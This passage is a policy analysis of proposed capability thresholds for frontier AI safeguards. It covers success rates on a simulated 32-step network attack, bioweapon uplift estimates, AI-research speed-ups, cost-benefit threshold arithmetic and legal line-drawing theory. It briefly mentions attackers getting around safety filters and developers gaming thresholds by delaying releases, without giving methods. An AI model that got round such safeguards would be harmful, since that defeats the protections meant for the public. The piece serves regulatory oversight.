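The threshold they propose does not come from these sums. Its lowest level requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, using up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues write that the justification for this line "does not depend on the dollar calculation". They could not have derived it from their own figures, because if a model never completed the attack and everything else stayed the same, they would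 still expect about $49.9 billion of extra harm, mostly from phishing and other simple crimes. For GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in two of ten attempts, the figure rises only to $55.9 billion. A limit of $1 billion would therefore be exceeded long before a model first completed the attack.

They defend the line partly by arguing that the first complete attacks mark "a genuine capability-regime transition". This comes close to the opposite error, treating gradual change as a jump. Of the 32 steps in the task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 on average, Opus 4.6 completed 16, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed 22. The first two never finished, and Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten. On a task this long, steady improvement can easily look like a sudden jump if only complete attacks are counted. Luck may also have played a part. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but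 a model that succeeds one time in five has an 11% chance of doing the same.

Anterola and colleagues also prefer a threshold of "more than zero" to a success rate such as 5% because they would have to defend the choice of 5%. But success rates keep rising as models get more tokens, so a model that always fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and someone now has to defend the choice of 100 million instead.

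The verdict can also depend on the number of attempts, as it did in the Fudan team's larger study. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the chosen type of interval, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would probably not trigger the rule in ten attempts, but would have a 92% chance of triggering it in fifty. Regulators could fix both numbers in advance, as Anterola and colleagues recommend. This would make the rule clear and checkable, though regulators would have chosen the line rather than discovered it.

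The case for having some common line is stronger than the case for this exact one. In April 2026, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's policy required none for the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, the better hacker, because the policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview anyway. The proposed rule would have required safeguards for both models. It would still have done so with a limit of 80 million tokens, provided each model still finished the attack at least once.

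The proposal's higher levels cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended systems. Some AI systems can already do the first. One set of cooperating AI agents has found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

### Biology and automated research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not yet propose a working threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Investigators can check such estimates for cybercrime against plenty of records, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to do the same. Existing tests also mostly measure knowledge, where AI already helps a great deal, and reveal little about the practical stages. If a practical stage succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the whole attack cannot succeed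 more often than that, however much AI helps with the other stages.

They describe a future threshold that would apply if expert estimates showed AI multiplying the chance of a successful attack by more than a set amount, perhaps two, with most of the gain at the practical stages. The factor of two comes from Anthropic's trials, in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. It would be a mistake to feel much safer at 1.97 than at 2.03, especially since the trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error.

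Automated AI research could cause harm in too many ways to model, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. A model would cross their threshold by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers to fit thresholds that companies already had. OpenAI's refers to five times the normal speed for several months, and Anthropic's to double the speed for a year. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed produces 24, so both add 12 months' worth to the usual amount.

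Mythos Preview scored 161 on an index that combines many tests. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the rate of 16.4 in an earlier period, so Mythos Preview did not cross the line.

The two companies' thresholds match only for those exact durations. If Anthropic kept up a speed of 2.66 for a year, it would gain about 20 months of extra progress, far more than the 12 that both thresholds imply, without reaching a speed of five. Anterola and colleagues intend their line as a minimum and would let companies adopt stricter ones, but a regulator who relied on it alone would miss a long, moderate acceleration.

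### When nobody knows the harm

One objection is that many of the inputs to this arithmetic are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The $500 billion comes from published research, but the true figure could plausibly be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They chose the ten types of attack and their shares to add up to the total. Their estimates of how much AI adds, and of how much each restriction on access helps, are mostly their own judgement. They assume that AI does nothing for defenders. They also have two estimates of how often a model would succeed at one kind of attack, 8% from multiplying the stages and 60% from the simulation, and cannot explain the gap.

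Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on how to build such models. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

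A broad range of estimates can still support some conclusions. Anterola and colleagues make strong claims only about public access to a model like Mythos Preview. They put the expected harm from public access above $1 billion, even with the lowest figure for cybercrime. Their other guesses would together have to be nearly 14 times too high for the expected harm to be below $1 billion. They make no strong claims about access for vetted customers, because that estimate depends heavily on how well the vetting works.

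In the invented example, a tenfold error in the estimate of harm moves *x*\* by one point. If the harm could be ten times larger or smaller than the estimate, the right line is somewhere between 0.7 and 2.7. That is a wide grey zone, but systems at 0.5 clearly do not need the safeguards and systems at 3 clearly do.

Uncertainty about the harm is also a reason to choose a lower line. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be ten times the estimate or one-tenth of it. The average is then about five times the estimate, so the safeguards are justified on average from about 1.0 upwards instead of 1.7. Leaving the line where it was, or abolishing it, because the harm is unknown ignores the possibility that matters most, which is that the harm is ten times the estimate. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

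### Crowding under the line

Safeguards cost a developer $40 million if its system scores 1.71 but nothing if it scores 1.69, so we should expect many systems to score 1.69.

This does little harm if the scores are accurate. The safeguards would barely have been worth buying for a system whose true capability is 1.69, and a developer that makes its system less dangerous to avoid the cost has served the rule's purpose. The harm comes from systems that only appear to be below the line. If a system's true capability is 2.2 and its developer gets it to score 1.69, the missing safeguards cost society about $87 million a year.

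Rules based on timing are especially easy to exploit. Anterola and colleagues note that a company could delay a release to stay under their threshold for automated research, which is progress at five times the trend. Suppose a new model scores 25 points higher than the last one and is ready 100 days after it. Progress has been 5.6 times as fast as the trend, which is over the threshold. If the company waits another 12 days, the figure falls just below five, although the model is the same and staff may have been using it all along. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest outside audits if companies start delaying releases. Audits would also help with flattering test scores, particularly if developers did not know in advance which tests the auditors would use.

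### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The formula treats a dollar of harm and a dollar of safeguards as equal, although the people harmed are mostly not the people who pay for the safeguards. Some of the harm is death or injury, which not everyone is willing to put a dollar value on. No calculation can settle how much risk some people may impose on others.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear industry is deliberately stricter about larger accidents, so an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

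This is a good argument about who should set the line. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and Raman and colleagues want governments, companies and the public to deliberate together. The argument is weaker as a reason not to do the calculation, because the calculation shows how much each political choice changes the threshold. If a legislature counts a dollar of harm to bystanders twice as much as a dollar of developers' costs, *x*\* falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Opponents can then dispute the weighting rather than whether 1.4 is a real boundary.

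### Several small steps instead of one large one

*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) calls a law smooth if a gradual change in what someone does leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if a gradual change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. In many American states, a reckless driver who kills someone may be guilty of either manslaughter or murder, depending on how reckless the driver was. Recklessness comes in degrees, and Kolber observes that the line between the two crimes "isn't carved by nature", but crossing it can add many years to a sentence. If jurors put the line slightly in the wrong place, the sentence will be slightly wrong under a smooth law but may be terribly wrong under a bumpy one.

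Kolber objects, in part, that courts ask jurors to draw this line without telling them what sentence follows on each side. He compares this to lining up a hundred women by height and asking someone where they become tall. Nobody can answer sensibly without knowing whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. A capability threshold likewise has no correct position until we know which safeguards it triggers.

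Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, argue that lawmakers can frequently replace a sharp line with a sliding scale, and that the scale often serves their goals better.

In the example, suppose a developer can buy the safeguards in two parts. Basic filters cost $10 million and remove half the harm. The rest of the package costs another $30 million and removes a further 30% of the original harm. The filters are worth buying once expected harm reaches $20 million, at a capability of 1.3. The rest is worth buying once expected harm reaches $100 million, at a capability of 2.0.

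| Capability | Harm plus safeguards, one line at 1.7 | Harm plus safeguards, lines at 1.3 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | $40 million | $30 million |
| 1.8 | $53 million | $42 million |

The two-step rule does better on both sides of the old line. It also gives developers less incentive to stay just below a line, since crossing either one now costs them at most $30 million instead of $40 million.

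More steps are not always better, because each one gives developers and regulators another boundary to dispute, and the steps are useless if tests cannot tell a system at 1.3 from one at 1.7. Some decisions also cannot be divided into steps. Once a developer has let the public download a model, it cannot take the copies back, so a rule about that decision will always have a large jump.

### A calculated line is still a chosen one

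Two of the three quantities used to calculate the threshold *x*\* describe the safeguards. If engineers halve the cost of the safeguards, *x*\* falls from 1.7 to 1.4, and a system at 1.6 that was below the line is now above it, although the system hasn't changed. Because *x*\* comes out of an equation, people may mistake it for a fact about AI systems, and a report that gave it as 1.69897 would encourage that mistake.

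The threshold can also rise when the filters become less effective, which looks perverse. Suppose attackers learn to get around many of the filters, so that the filters remove only 40% of the harm. *x*\* then rises to 2.0. Under the rule, a system at 1.9 no longer needs the filters, even though it is at least as dangerous as before, with about $79 million of expected harm a year. These filters are no longer worth buying for that system, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the system is safe because it is "below the threshold".

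If the filters stopped working altogether, paying for them would not be justified however dangerous the system was, so the formula would require nothing of developers. A regulator therefore also needs a limit that does not depend on the price or quality of the safeguards, like the British nuclear regulator's limit of one in 10,000. A developer whose system exceeded such a limit would have to find safeguards that work or keep the system off the market.
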